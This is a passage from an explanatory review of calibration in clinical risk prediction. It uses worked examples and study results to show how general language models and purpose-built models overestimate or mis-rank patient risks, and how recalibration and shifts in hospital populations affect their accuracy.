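The loosest check compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. Researchers often report it as a ratio of observed to expected events. *On-Device ECG and Vital-Sign Prediction of 24-Hour Mortality and Unplanned ICU Admission* evaluates MEDI-AI, a purpose-built model for emergency patients. The model's ratio for death within 24 hours was 0.684, so about 68 patients died for every 100 deaths expected from its predicted risks.

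A second check is whether the predictions have the right spread. Researchers fit a logistic regression that relates the predictions $p$ to the outcomes that followed:

$$\text{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = \alpha + \beta \times \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{where } \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A well-calibrated model has an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and a slope $\beta$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

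*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that combines a language model with a conventional one. The system's calibration intercept was close to zero (−0.06), but its slope was 0.513, so a stated 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 74%, and a stated 10% to about 23%. These errors can cancel out in the average, so a correct average is weak evidence that the individual percentages are accurate.

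A calibration curve is a stricter test than a calibration slope. Researchers group patients by predicted risk and plot each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The curve can show, for example, that predictions are accurate up to 30% but much too high beyond that.

A model can have a perfect calibration curve and still be wrong about subgroups. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of death and 100 of them die, so the prediction matches the overall death rate. If half the patients are men, of whom 15% die, and half are women, of whom 5% die, the 10% estimate is too low for the men and too high for the women.

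### Two measures of calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve in one number. It is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the number of patients $n_b$ in each group $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average prediction}_b - \text{observed share}_b\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that the percentages are off by ten points on average. This average is weighted by group size, so a large error in a small group barely changes it. Badly misjudging 10 patients out of 1,000 can add at most 0.01.

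The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the prediction $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. To see how they behave, imagine 1,000 patients of whom 500 have a 2% risk of death, 300 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 20% risk. If deaths occur at exactly those rates, 65 patients die. The table compares four models:

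| Predictions | AUROC | Deaths predicted | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct risks | 0.76 | 65 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Every risk doubled | 0.76 | 130 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 6.5% for everyone | 0.50 | 65 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Doubling every predicted risk leaves the AUROC at 0.76, so a hospital could not tell from the AUROC that the model predicts twice as many deaths as will occur.

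No single number in the table is enough to judge a model. The model in the third row gives every patient the average risk, so it has a perfect ECE but cannot tell one patient from another. It also has a better Brier score than the doubled model, even though the doubled model is much more useful because a hospital could fix it by halving its percentages.

### MedJev's predictions of hospital death

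Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this premise with MedJev, an open model they released in October 2026. It has 9 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. Other developers had tuned the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B to choose between lettered options, and Lee and colleagues adapted that version further on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV. MedJev's results may not carry over to frontier chat models such as GPT or Claude.

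MedJev's confidence was well calibrated on medical exam questions. When the model gave an answer an 80% chance of being correct, the answer was correct about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028 on one set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 0.039 on another, and 0.063 on case vignettes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Its predictions about patients were very different. Lee and colleagues asked it, 24 hours after admission, whether each patient would die in hospital. The average predicted risk was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Yet the same predictions had an AUROC of 0.926, ranking patients about as well as XGBoost's did.

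The comparison with XGBoost somewhat favors MedJev, because Lee and colleagues trained XGBoost on at most 1,000 admissions, although 265,273 were available. At the usual death rate, 1,000 admissions include only about 22 deaths.

The error was not confined to death:

| Outcome | Share who had it | MedJev's ECE | After local recalibration | XGBoost's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.286 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
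| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.272 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.191 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37.9% | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 44.9% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

MedJev's error shrinks steadily as the outcome's frequency approaches 50%. So does that of Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE falls from 0.426 for death to 0.14 for admission after two hours. One plausible reason is that these models start from roughly even odds between "yes" and "no" and adjust for how ill the patient looks, without allowing enough for how rare the outcome is. This would also explain the good exam results, because the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the options, which makes even odds a suitable starting point.

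A well-written exam question contains enough information to determine its answer, so a model's uncertainty comes mostly from gaps in its knowledge. But two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so good calibration on exams is little evidence that a model will be well calibrated when it predicts patient outcomes.

MedJev was adapted using notes from the same hospital as the test patients, and Lee and colleagues do not report whether they left out the test patients' own notes. If those notes were included, the model may have been trained on discharge summaries that record who died, which could have improved its ranking of patients. But this can account for only a small part of the result, because Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.899 without the adaptation. It also would not explain why the percentages were too high.

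### What this error would do on a ward

Suppose a hospital used MedJev's unadjusted percentages for 1,000 such patients. The predictions would add up to 312 deaths, and 26 patients would die.

Suppose a nurse reviews every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Lee and colleagues do not report how many patients that would be, but for 1,000 predictions to average 31.2%, at least 236 must be 10% or higher. The number is that low only if all 236 predictions are 100%. If they average a more realistic 50%, the nurse has at least 530 patients to review. At most 26 of those patients will die, so the nurse makes about 20 reviews for each death, even if the model misses none.

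The hospital chose its threshold on the assumption that a patient who just reaches it has a 10% chance of dying. If the real chance is closer to 1%, the threshold includes patients at much lower risk than the hospital intended. Inflated percentages could also harm individual patients. A physician who reads that a patient has a 60% risk of dying, when the real risk is 8%, might raise palliative care with the family.

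### The Brier trap

Researchers often treat a low Brier score as a sign of good calibration, and with rare outcomes this can be badly misleading. The comparison of GPT and boosted trees by Brown and colleagues contains a striking example. These are their results for ICU transfer, with the Brier scores added:

| Model | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
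| Boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance, yet its Brier score was far better than GPT-4's and almost as good as that of the boosted trees. This is probably because few patients went to the ICU and GPT-3.5 answered "no" with high confidence for nearly everyone, though the article reports neither the ICU-transfer rate nor the spread of GPT-3.5's answers. A model that gives every patient a risk of 0% has a Brier score equal to the share of patients who have the outcome, so it would score 0.06 if 6% of patients went to the ICU.

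The order reversed on Brown and colleagues' discharge task. GPT-3.5 had a Brier score of 0.384 and GPT-4 had 0.251, against 0.134 for the trees. Neither GPT model improved on the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 50% for every patient. The calibration curves are more reliable evidence of calibration than the Brier scores. On both tasks, the curve for the trees lay almost exactly on the diagonal, and the curves for both GPT models were far from it.

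Brier scores can be misleading for other models too. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small clinical language model on MIMIC-IV notes. The model had a lower (better) Brier score for death in hospital than for death within 30 days (0.029 vs. 0.038), but its AUROC was much worse (0.641 vs. 0.890).

Comparing a model's Brier score with the score for giving every patient the average risk is a simple safeguard against overrating the model. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* includes this comparison for purpose-built models that identify the cause of a respiratory infection. The models averaged 0.0838, only slightly better than the 0.0847 for the average-risk prediction.

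A model can also get a good ECE for a rare outcome by giving almost everyone a low probability. Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model, appears to have done this in Lee and colleagues' tests. Its ECE for death in hospital was only 0.02, far better than MedJev's 0.286, but its AUROC was 0.711. For admission after two hours, its ECE was 0.38.

### Calibration in other general models

MedJev's error fits a wider pattern. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and social surveys, and took the probabilities from the models' answer scores. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, although their median AUROCs were respectable, at 0.72 and 0.71.

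Ren and colleagues found that many calibration curves lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, meaning that the models' probabilities for that task were consistently too low or consistently too high. The models often identified which features mattered but were wrong about how common the outcome was. Earlier research had instead described language models as overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. The models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and most of the datasets were not medical, but MedJev made the same kind of error on patients a year later.

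Asking a model for a written percentage does not remove the problem. In *TRIAGE*, GPT-5.1's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.085 for death in hospital and 0.161 for sepsis within six hours. The open model gpt-oss-120b did worse, at 0.263 and 0.321, which suggests that stronger models are better calibrated. But GPT-5.1's average error of 16 percentage points for sepsis is still too large for any threshold near 10%.

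Letting the model reason before it answers can make its probabilities less reliable. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b whether each of 3,228 ICU patients in MIMIC-III would die in hospital, and read the probability from its answer scores. When the model answered immediately, its confidence ranged from 50% to 100% across patients. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as a statement that the patient was likely to die, and the final answer repeated it.

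The researchers then took ten separate responses per patient and used the share that predicted death as the risk, which gave an ECE of 0.236. Adding a one-sentence instruction to weigh the evidence for both survival and death lowered the ECE slightly, to 0.205.

In the most recent large test, *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for each patient's chance of being alive at half-year intervals over ten years. The patients had one of five cancers and came from either MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, or Providence, a network of 51 US hospitals. The researchers compared the model's estimates with those from random survival forests, which average many decision trees and were trained separately for each cancer and dataset.

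GPT-5.6-Sol's strengths were almost the reverse of MedJev's. Its average survival curves stayed close to observed survival for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then became too pessimistic. But it ranked patients less well than the forests for every cancer in both datasets. It seems to have been fairly good at estimating how long people with a given cancer live, but less good at predicting which patients would do better or worse than average.

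The researchers also formally tested the whole curve. If the curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of survival is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. According to the results section, GPT-5.6-Sol failed this test for all five cancers in both datasets. The discussion section contradicts this and reports adequate calibration for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. The forests passed for all five cancers in MSK-CHORD but for few or none at Providence. Some of the Providence groups had thousands of patients, enough for the test to detect small errors, so a failure does not by itself show that the curves were far off. The researchers did not check whether calibration differed between demographic groups.

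Earlier studies tested language models on cardiovascular risk. As Zambrano Chaves and colleagues recount, Han and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked people by ten-year risk about as well as existing clinical scores did. Marafino and Liu (2023) had reported poor calibration for ChatGPT-3.5 on the same kind of task. The two studies used different models, so they do not show that one model both ranked people well and was poorly calibrated, but their combined results fit the pattern that later tests found.

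### Calibration in purpose-built models

Purpose-built models can be badly calibrated too, so comparisons that assume they are well calibrated are unfair to general models. *Prediction of the 10-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* tested two American scores, the Framingham score and the pooled cohort equations, on Koreans. Both ranked people acceptably, with AUROCs above 0.70, but overestimated their risk. The predictions of a new model that the researchers fitted to Korean data agreed well with what happened.

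Training on local data does not guarantee good calibration either. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports calibration slopes of 2.78 to 3.53 for models that predict death in intensive care, even after the researchers adapted the models to each database. Those models ranked patients well, but their predicted risks were much too close together. MEDI-AI's slope was even higher, at 5.62.

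A hospital needs to check the calibration of any model. A purpose-built model has a better starting point, though, because fitting brings its average prediction close to the observed rate in at least one place.

### Words instead of numbers

Many clinicians and patients will see a phrase such as "very likely" instead of a percentage. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether language models choose such phrases sensibly. They simulated the output of a prediction model and gave nine language models 100 sampled probabilities for each case. They asked each language model to describe the likelihood, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

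Calibration here has a looser meaning, in which a language model scored well if it used stronger phrases for higher numbers, even if the phrases did not suit the numbers. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same case again, but their phrases did not reliably get stronger as the numbers rose. They were substantially worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Supplying the summary statistics, so that the models did not have to work them out, did not solve the problem. The wording also varied with the subject, which ranged from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

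Even a well-chosen description of risk cannot be more accurate than the estimate it is based on. If a model turns an 8% risk into 60% and then calls it "likely", the word correctly describes a wrong estimate. A reader who sees only the word has less chance of noticing the error, because "likely" doesn't give a specific frequency to compare with what happens.

### How recalibration works

Recalibration corrects a model's percentages without retraining the model. One standard method, Platt scaling, uses patients with known outcomes to fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and then converts each prediction $p$ into a new one, $p'$:

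$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b \times \text{logit}(p)$$

The intercept $a$ moves all predictions up or down, and $b$ spreads them out or draws them together. MedJev's formula for turning scores into percentages includes a term like $a$, but the published settings leave it at zero.

An intercept of about −2.83 would turn MedJev's average prediction of 31.2% into 2.6%. With $b$ left at 1, this divides the odds of death by about 17. A stated risk of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and dividing by 17 gives odds of 0.088 to 1, or a risk of about 8%. The same shift applied to other predictions gives:

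| MedJev's stated risk | After the shift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 31.2% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% |

These figures only illustrate the size of the correction, since Lee and colleagues fitted both $a$ and $b$, and their fitted values would give somewhat different results. With these figures, a nurse who wanted to review patients with a real risk of at least 10% would have to ignore everyone with a stated risk below about 65%.

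Changing only the temperature could not achieve this, because it is equivalent to setting $a$ to zero, which prevents any prediction from crossing 50%. Changing the temperature helps when a model is overconfident, but not when all its percentages are too high.

Recalibration worked well for MedJev, reducing the ECE for death from 0.286 to 0.007 and bringing the ECE for the other outcomes to 0.05 or less. Lee and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of patients and tested it on another, which is essential. The MEDI-AI researchers fitted and tested their correction on the same patients. Their model's Brier score for death fell from 0.0212 to 0.0043, but as they acknowledge, this does not show that the correction would work on other patients.

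It is less clear how many patients the correction needs. Lee and colleagues say in their abstract that 50 to 200 labelled patients were enough to reduce the ECE to 0.007. In their detailed results, however, the ECE was about 0.03 for death with 50 patients, and between 0.014 and 0.064 across the yes-or-no outcomes with 200, so reaching 0.007 probably took more than 200 patients.

Fitting to 50 patients would also be unreliable for any rare outcome. At a death rate of 2.6%, a random sample of 50 contains about one death on average, and roughly one sample in four contains none. When a sample contains no deaths, the fitting procedure pushes every predicted risk towards zero.

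### Is calibration a solved problem?

For some uses, poor calibration is a minor objection to general models if a few hundred patients are enough to correct the percentages. After recalibration, MedJev had a lower ECE than XGBoost on four of the five outcomes in the table above. With up to 1,000 labelled patients, neither XGBoost nor a simpler text-based model ranked patients by risk of death in hospital as well as MedJev did. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled patients could reasonably prefer a recalibrated general model for that outcome.

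But recalibration cannot improve a poor ranking, because patients stay in the same order as long as $b$ is positive. MedJev's AUROC for predicting admission from triage trailed XGBoost's by as much after recalibration as before. A single correction for everyone can also leave the percentages wrong for subgroups. If a model overestimates risk for men and underestimates it for women, no choice of $a$ and $b$ fixes both.

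Recalibration also has to be done separately for each outcome. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature correction on one set of exam questions and applied it to other sets. The ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.038 on a closely related exam and from 0.071 to 0.112 on a set of diagnostic cases, and barely changed on the journal vignettes. They did not test whether a correction for one patient outcome works for another, but MedJev's errors differ so widely between outcomes that it probably would not. An intercept that corrects predictions of death would make predictions of admission far too low.

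A hospital can correct a general model's percentages only for outcomes it has already counted. This undercuts one of the model's main attractions, which is that it will attempt to predict any outcome a user can describe. A clinician who asks about an outcome the hospital hasn't counted gets an uncorrected number, and asking the model how far to trust it is little help. Ren and colleagues found that models' ratings of their own ability at a task were comparatively poor guides to how well they did.

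The need for local outcomes also weakens the argument that a general model requires no data. Someone has to define the outcome, find it in past records or wait for it to happen, and match it to predictions that use only what staff knew at the time. A hospital that has done this work can use the same patients to check a published score or train its own model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, XGBoost needed only about 200 labelled patients to rank emergency patients as well as MedJev at triage, and about 100 two hours after arrival.

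## General medical knowledge and the local patient population

The third premise is that a general model's rankings and percentages remain accurate at the hospital where staff will use them. That hospital may have older patients than those in published studies, admit people more readily or order different tests. Distribution shift is any difference between the patients, practices or measurements a model learned from and those where it is used. A purpose-built model faces this shift when a second hospital adopts it, but a general model faces it at every hospital because it did not learn from any one hospital's patients.

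### Four ways a hospital can differ

The most visible difference is in the mix of patients, which researchers call covariate shift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which patients' average age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. This wouldn't affect a perfect model if the same features still implied the same risk, but a real model may do worse on kinds of patients that were rare in its training data.

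Ranking patients by risk is also harder when they resemble each other. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on new patients. About a third of the drop seems to have occurred because the new patients were more alike.

Hospitals also differ in prevalence. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, defines prior-probability shift as a change in prevalence alone, where the characteristics of patients with the outcome and of patients without it stay the same. A hospital can correct for this shift with a short formula.

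Concept shift is a change in the relationship between features and outcome, so that the same record implies a different risk. This happened to EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, during a study in Great Britain and Ireland that ran from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of death of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% because patients' records indicated higher risk, but mortality had fallen to 2.8% as surgery became safer. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the problem. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to correct, because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. General models are exposed to it too, since much of the medical literature describes the results of past practice.

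Finally, hospitals measure and record things differently. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly, and they disagreed about what counted. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, note that two hospitals may use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests. A general model that reads the test's name should have less trouble with this than a model built on codes. However, the decision to order a test also carries information, because doctors often order one when they suspect something is wrong. A hospital that tests everyone and one that tests only worrying cases will produce different records for the same patient.

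These differences often occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that an unmeasured factor can change both the patients' features and how those features relate to the outcome.

### Correcting for prevalence

When only the prevalence differs, Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds that a patient has the outcome are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the patient's findings are among people with the outcome than among people without it. If the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, only the group's odds need replacing:

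$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the original prediction, $\pi$ is the prevalence in the training population, $\pi'$ is the prevalence at the new hospital, and $p'$ is the corrected prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives an equivalent rule for any number of outcome classes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, provide realistic prevalences for an example. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, occurred in 7.1% of hospital visits at Oregon Health & Science University and 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Suppose a well-calibrated model from Oregon gives a patient a 20% risk:

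| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for this patient in Oregon | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Odds for all patients in Oregon | 0.071 / 0.929 | 0.076 |
| Odds for all patients in Cleveland | 0.022 / 0.978 | 0.022 |
| Ratio of Cleveland's odds to Oregon's | 0.0225 / 0.0764 | 0.29 |
| Odds for this patient in Cleveland | 0.25 × 0.29 | 0.074 |
| Risk for this patient in Cleveland | 0.074 / 1.074 | 6.9% |

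At a threshold of 8%, a nurse would review this patient in Oregon but not in Cleveland, even though the two records are identical. If Cleveland used the Oregon percentages unchanged, it would expect 20 cases of sepsis among 100 such patients but find about 7.

The formula multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, which has the same effect as changing only the intercept in recalibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any error in the original prediction's log-odds stays the same size after the correction, although the error in percentage points may grow or shrink.

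A hospital can use the formula only if it knows both prevalences. The developers of a purpose-built model can report the prevalence in their training data, but a general model has no such figure because nobody chose a group of patients for it to learn from. A hospital would have to infer one by comparing the model's predictions with local outcomes, and that amounts to recalibration.

### The same patient at two hospitals

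Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department in the evening with chest pain, and his heart tracing and first blood test are normal. Hospital A has empty beds and a rule that patients over 65 with chest pain stay overnight for a second test. Hospital B is full, so its staff repeat the test after three hours and send most such patients home with a clinic appointment the next day. Hospital A might admit 80 of every 100 patients like him, while Hospital B might admit 25.

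A man might have the same risk of a heart attack at two hospitals, but an 80% probability of admission at Hospital A and a 25% probability at Hospital B. A general model that receives only his record cannot tell which hospital he is in. A prediction of 80% would be correct at Hospital A but 55 percentage points too high at Hospital B, and a prediction of 50% would be wrong at both. Better medical knowledge would not help, because the difference depends on each hospital's beds and admission rules, which are not in textbooks.

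The prevalence formula would not help much either. Suppose Hospital A admits 40% of all its emergency patients and Hospital B admits 30%. Rescaling the 80% estimate gives 72% for Hospital B, but the true figure is 25%. The hospitals may treat strokes and broken hips identically and differ only on chest pain, and applying the same correction to every patient would miss that difference.

A clinician could describe the local rules in the prompt, which should at least move the estimate in the right direction. The language model would still lack information such as how often staff make exceptions and how many beds are free that night. Counting earlier patients' outcomes captures all of this without anyone describing it. A purpose-built model trained at Hospital A would also be wrong at Hospital B, unless its developers trained it on data from both hospitals and included the hospital as a feature,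 as Kaiser did.

### Biological and operational outcomes

Operational outcomes, such as admission, discharge, length of stay, transfer to the ICU and an insurer's refusal to pay, depend heavily on what staff and institutions decide. Biological outcomes, such as the growth of a tumour or death from a heart attack, depend mostly on the patient's disease, so general medical knowledge should carry over better to them.

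The ranking results roughly fit this distinction. In the NYU tests by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 predicted death in hospital far better than readmission, length of stay or denied insurance claims. MedJev trailed XGBoost in predicting admission from the emergency department but not in predicting death. Jiang and colleagues suspected a shortage of public text about the operational outcomes. Differences in local practice may partly explain that shortage.

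The negative result from Brown and colleagues is strong evidence against using GPT-4 to predict next-day discharge or transfer to the ICU. Both outcomes depend on local practice, so the result is weaker evidence about outcomes that depend mainly on disease.

Few outcomes depend on biology alone. For example, a hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice records fewer deaths in hospital than one that keeps them. Treatment can also change how a feature relates to the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model for predicting death from pneumonia in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. These patients survived more often because staff usually sent them straight to the ICU. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, but using it to justify sending someone with asthma home would have been dangerous.

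Operational outcomes, such as whether a patient has surgery, can still be easy to predict at the hospital where a model was trained. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found a median AUROC of 0.87 for predicting knee surgery, compared with 0.78 for structural damage and 0.79 for worsening symptoms. The reviewers caution that surgery also reflects factors other than disease, including access to care. A model trained to predict surgery in one health system may do much worse in another, and only 27% of the studies included external validation.

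### Survival estimates for five cancers

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the Providence health network, compared GPT-5.6-Sol with random survival forests at predicting survival with cancer. This is a favourable test for general medical knowledge because cancer survival depends on biology more than most predicted outcomes do. They gave the model a short paragraph describing each patient's age, cancer stage, mutations and other details. They chose GPT-5.6-Sol for the main results from nine OpenAI models, based on tests in a separate set of patients.

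The researchers derived an expected survival time from each predicted survival curve and measured how far it was from the patient's actual survival time. These are some of the average errors:

| Cancer and dataset | GPT-5.6-Sol | Survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 years | 6.58 years |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 years | 2.16 years |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 years | 4.32 years |
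| Pancreas, Providence | 2.93 years | 2.77 years |
| Colon and rectum, Providence | 7.71 years | 6.54 years |

GPT-5.6-Sol was not trained on these patients, yet its error was within 10% of the forest's for lung cancer in both datasets and for pancreatic cancer at Providence. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, it was more accurate than the forest. Its error was also lower for breast cancer at Providence, but that comparison is unreliable because more than half of those patients were still alive after 20 years.

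All of these errors are harder to interpret because some patients were still alive and their survival times were unknown. The researchers filled in an expected time for them using the survival curve of the training patients. Only 35% of the prostate patients in the MSK-CHORD test set had died. For the rest, the measure compares GPT's estimate with a figure derived partly from the average patient, which probably favours a model that describes the typical course well. The errors are also large in absolute terms, and an estimate that is off by five and a half years on average is little use to someone with prostate cancer who is planning for retirement.

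The researchers measured ranking with the concordance index, or c-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. It is roughly the share of pairs in which the patient who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. GPT-5.6-Sol scored lower than the forests throughout, even for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where it predicted survival times better. Its c-index there was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest. For lung cancer, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.72 to the forest's 0.76 in MSK-CHORD, and 0.71 to 0.75 at Providence.

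GPT-5.6-Sol's results also varied between institutions, and its error for lung cancer was twice as large at Providence as in MSK-CHORD. The forest's error doubled too, even though each forest was trained on patients from its own dataset, so most of the increase must come from the data. MSK-CHORD counts survival from the day a laboratory sequenced the tumour, while Providence counts it from the first drug treatment that acts on the whole body. The breast cancer patients in the two datasets were quite different. In the MSK-CHORD test set, 38% died during follow-up, compared with 16% at Providence, although the average follow-up at Providence was about twice as long. The researchers' sample prompt does not specify the date from which survival is counted, so a model could not adjust for it.

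Memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT's good results. MSK-CHORD is public and could have been in its training data, but the Providence records are private.

The researchers tested every forest only on the kind of patients it was trained on, which leaves a gap that matters for the third premise. A hospital without its own model might borrow one trained elsewhere, but the researchers did not take a forest trained on MSK-CHORD and test it on Providence patients. GPT-5.6-Sol might have done better against a borrowed forest.

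### How a model can be right on average and poor at ranking

It may seem odd that a model could estimate survival times well and still be poor at identifying who is at higher risk. Suppose 100 patients have the same cancer at the same stage. Half will live one year and half will live five. Two models make these predictions:

| Model | Patients who live 1 year | Patients who live 5 years | Average error | C-index |
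|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | 0.5 |
| Y | 3.5 years | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.0 |

Model X predicts average survival exactly and has the smaller error, but it cannot distinguish between patients. Model Y greatly overestimates every patient's survival but ranks the patients perfectly. X would be more useful to a patient who wants a rough idea of the typical course, and Y to a clinic deciding whom to see first.

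Medical literature contains much of the information needed to predict a patient's risk, such as the average survival for each cancer and stage. To distinguish between patients with the same cancer and stage, a model has to weigh many smaller details, including blood tests, mutations and earlier treatment. Fitting a model to data from thousands of patients provides those weights.

A test by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They first gave both models only the lung cancer patients' disease state (mainly the stage and whether the cancer had progressed). In MSK-CHORD, both had a c-index of 0.70. Adding all the other information raised the forest's c-index to 0.76 but GPT-5.6-Sol's only to 0.72. The contrast was weaker at Providence, where the extra information raised the forest's c-index from 0.64 to 0.75 and also raised GPT's, from 0.62 to 0.71.

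The researchers advise patients and clinicians to treat GPT's answers as rough estimates, not personal predictions. They think general models are most useful where no specialised model exists.

### Forecasts for knee osteoarthritis

A smaller study shows that a correct diagnosis is little evidence of a model's ability to forecast. Li (2026) enrolled 128 patients with knee osteoarthritis at a single centre and followed them for six months; 111 completed the study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a rheumatologist received the same interview records and imaging reports. Each gave a diagnosis, scored the patient's current condition and predicted what it would be six months later. A different senior physician then determined the actual outcomes.

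DeepSeek agreed with the physician's diagnosis in 105 of 111 patients. It also agreed well on two measures of severity: WOMAC, a questionnaire score for pain, stiffness and difficulty with movement, and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which describes the damage visible on an X-ray.

Its forecasts were much weaker. Li ran the model three times and compared it with both the rheumatologist and a "persistence model", which simply assumes that each patient's score will not change:

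| Forecaster | Average error in WOMAC score at six months | Correct X-ray grade at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologist | 3.86 | 96 of 111 |
| Assuming no change | 5.43 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three runs | 5.92 to 6.58 | 74 to 76 of 111 |

DeepSeek's predictions of change were therefore no better than those of the persistence model, which predicts no change. The rheumatologist clearly beat that model, so the changes were at least partly predictable. The rheumatologist may have benefited from experience with how patients at that centre usually progress, which is the kind of local knowledge a general model lacks.

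The study is small, tests one configuration of one model and includes no trained prediction model. But it compares the model with persistence, which many larger studies don't do. Diagnosing a patient means describing something already in the record, so a model can do it well without having learned how patients change.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Purpose-built models also fail when they are used away from where they were developed, which is the best objection to the argument above. According to Lasko and colleagues, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. They describe a common pattern in which a model does badly at a second hospital, improves once its developers add that hospital's data, and then performs almost at chance at a third.

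The best-documented modern example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics.

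Part of that drop came from how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The Michigan result therefore reflects both a new hospital and a stricter test.

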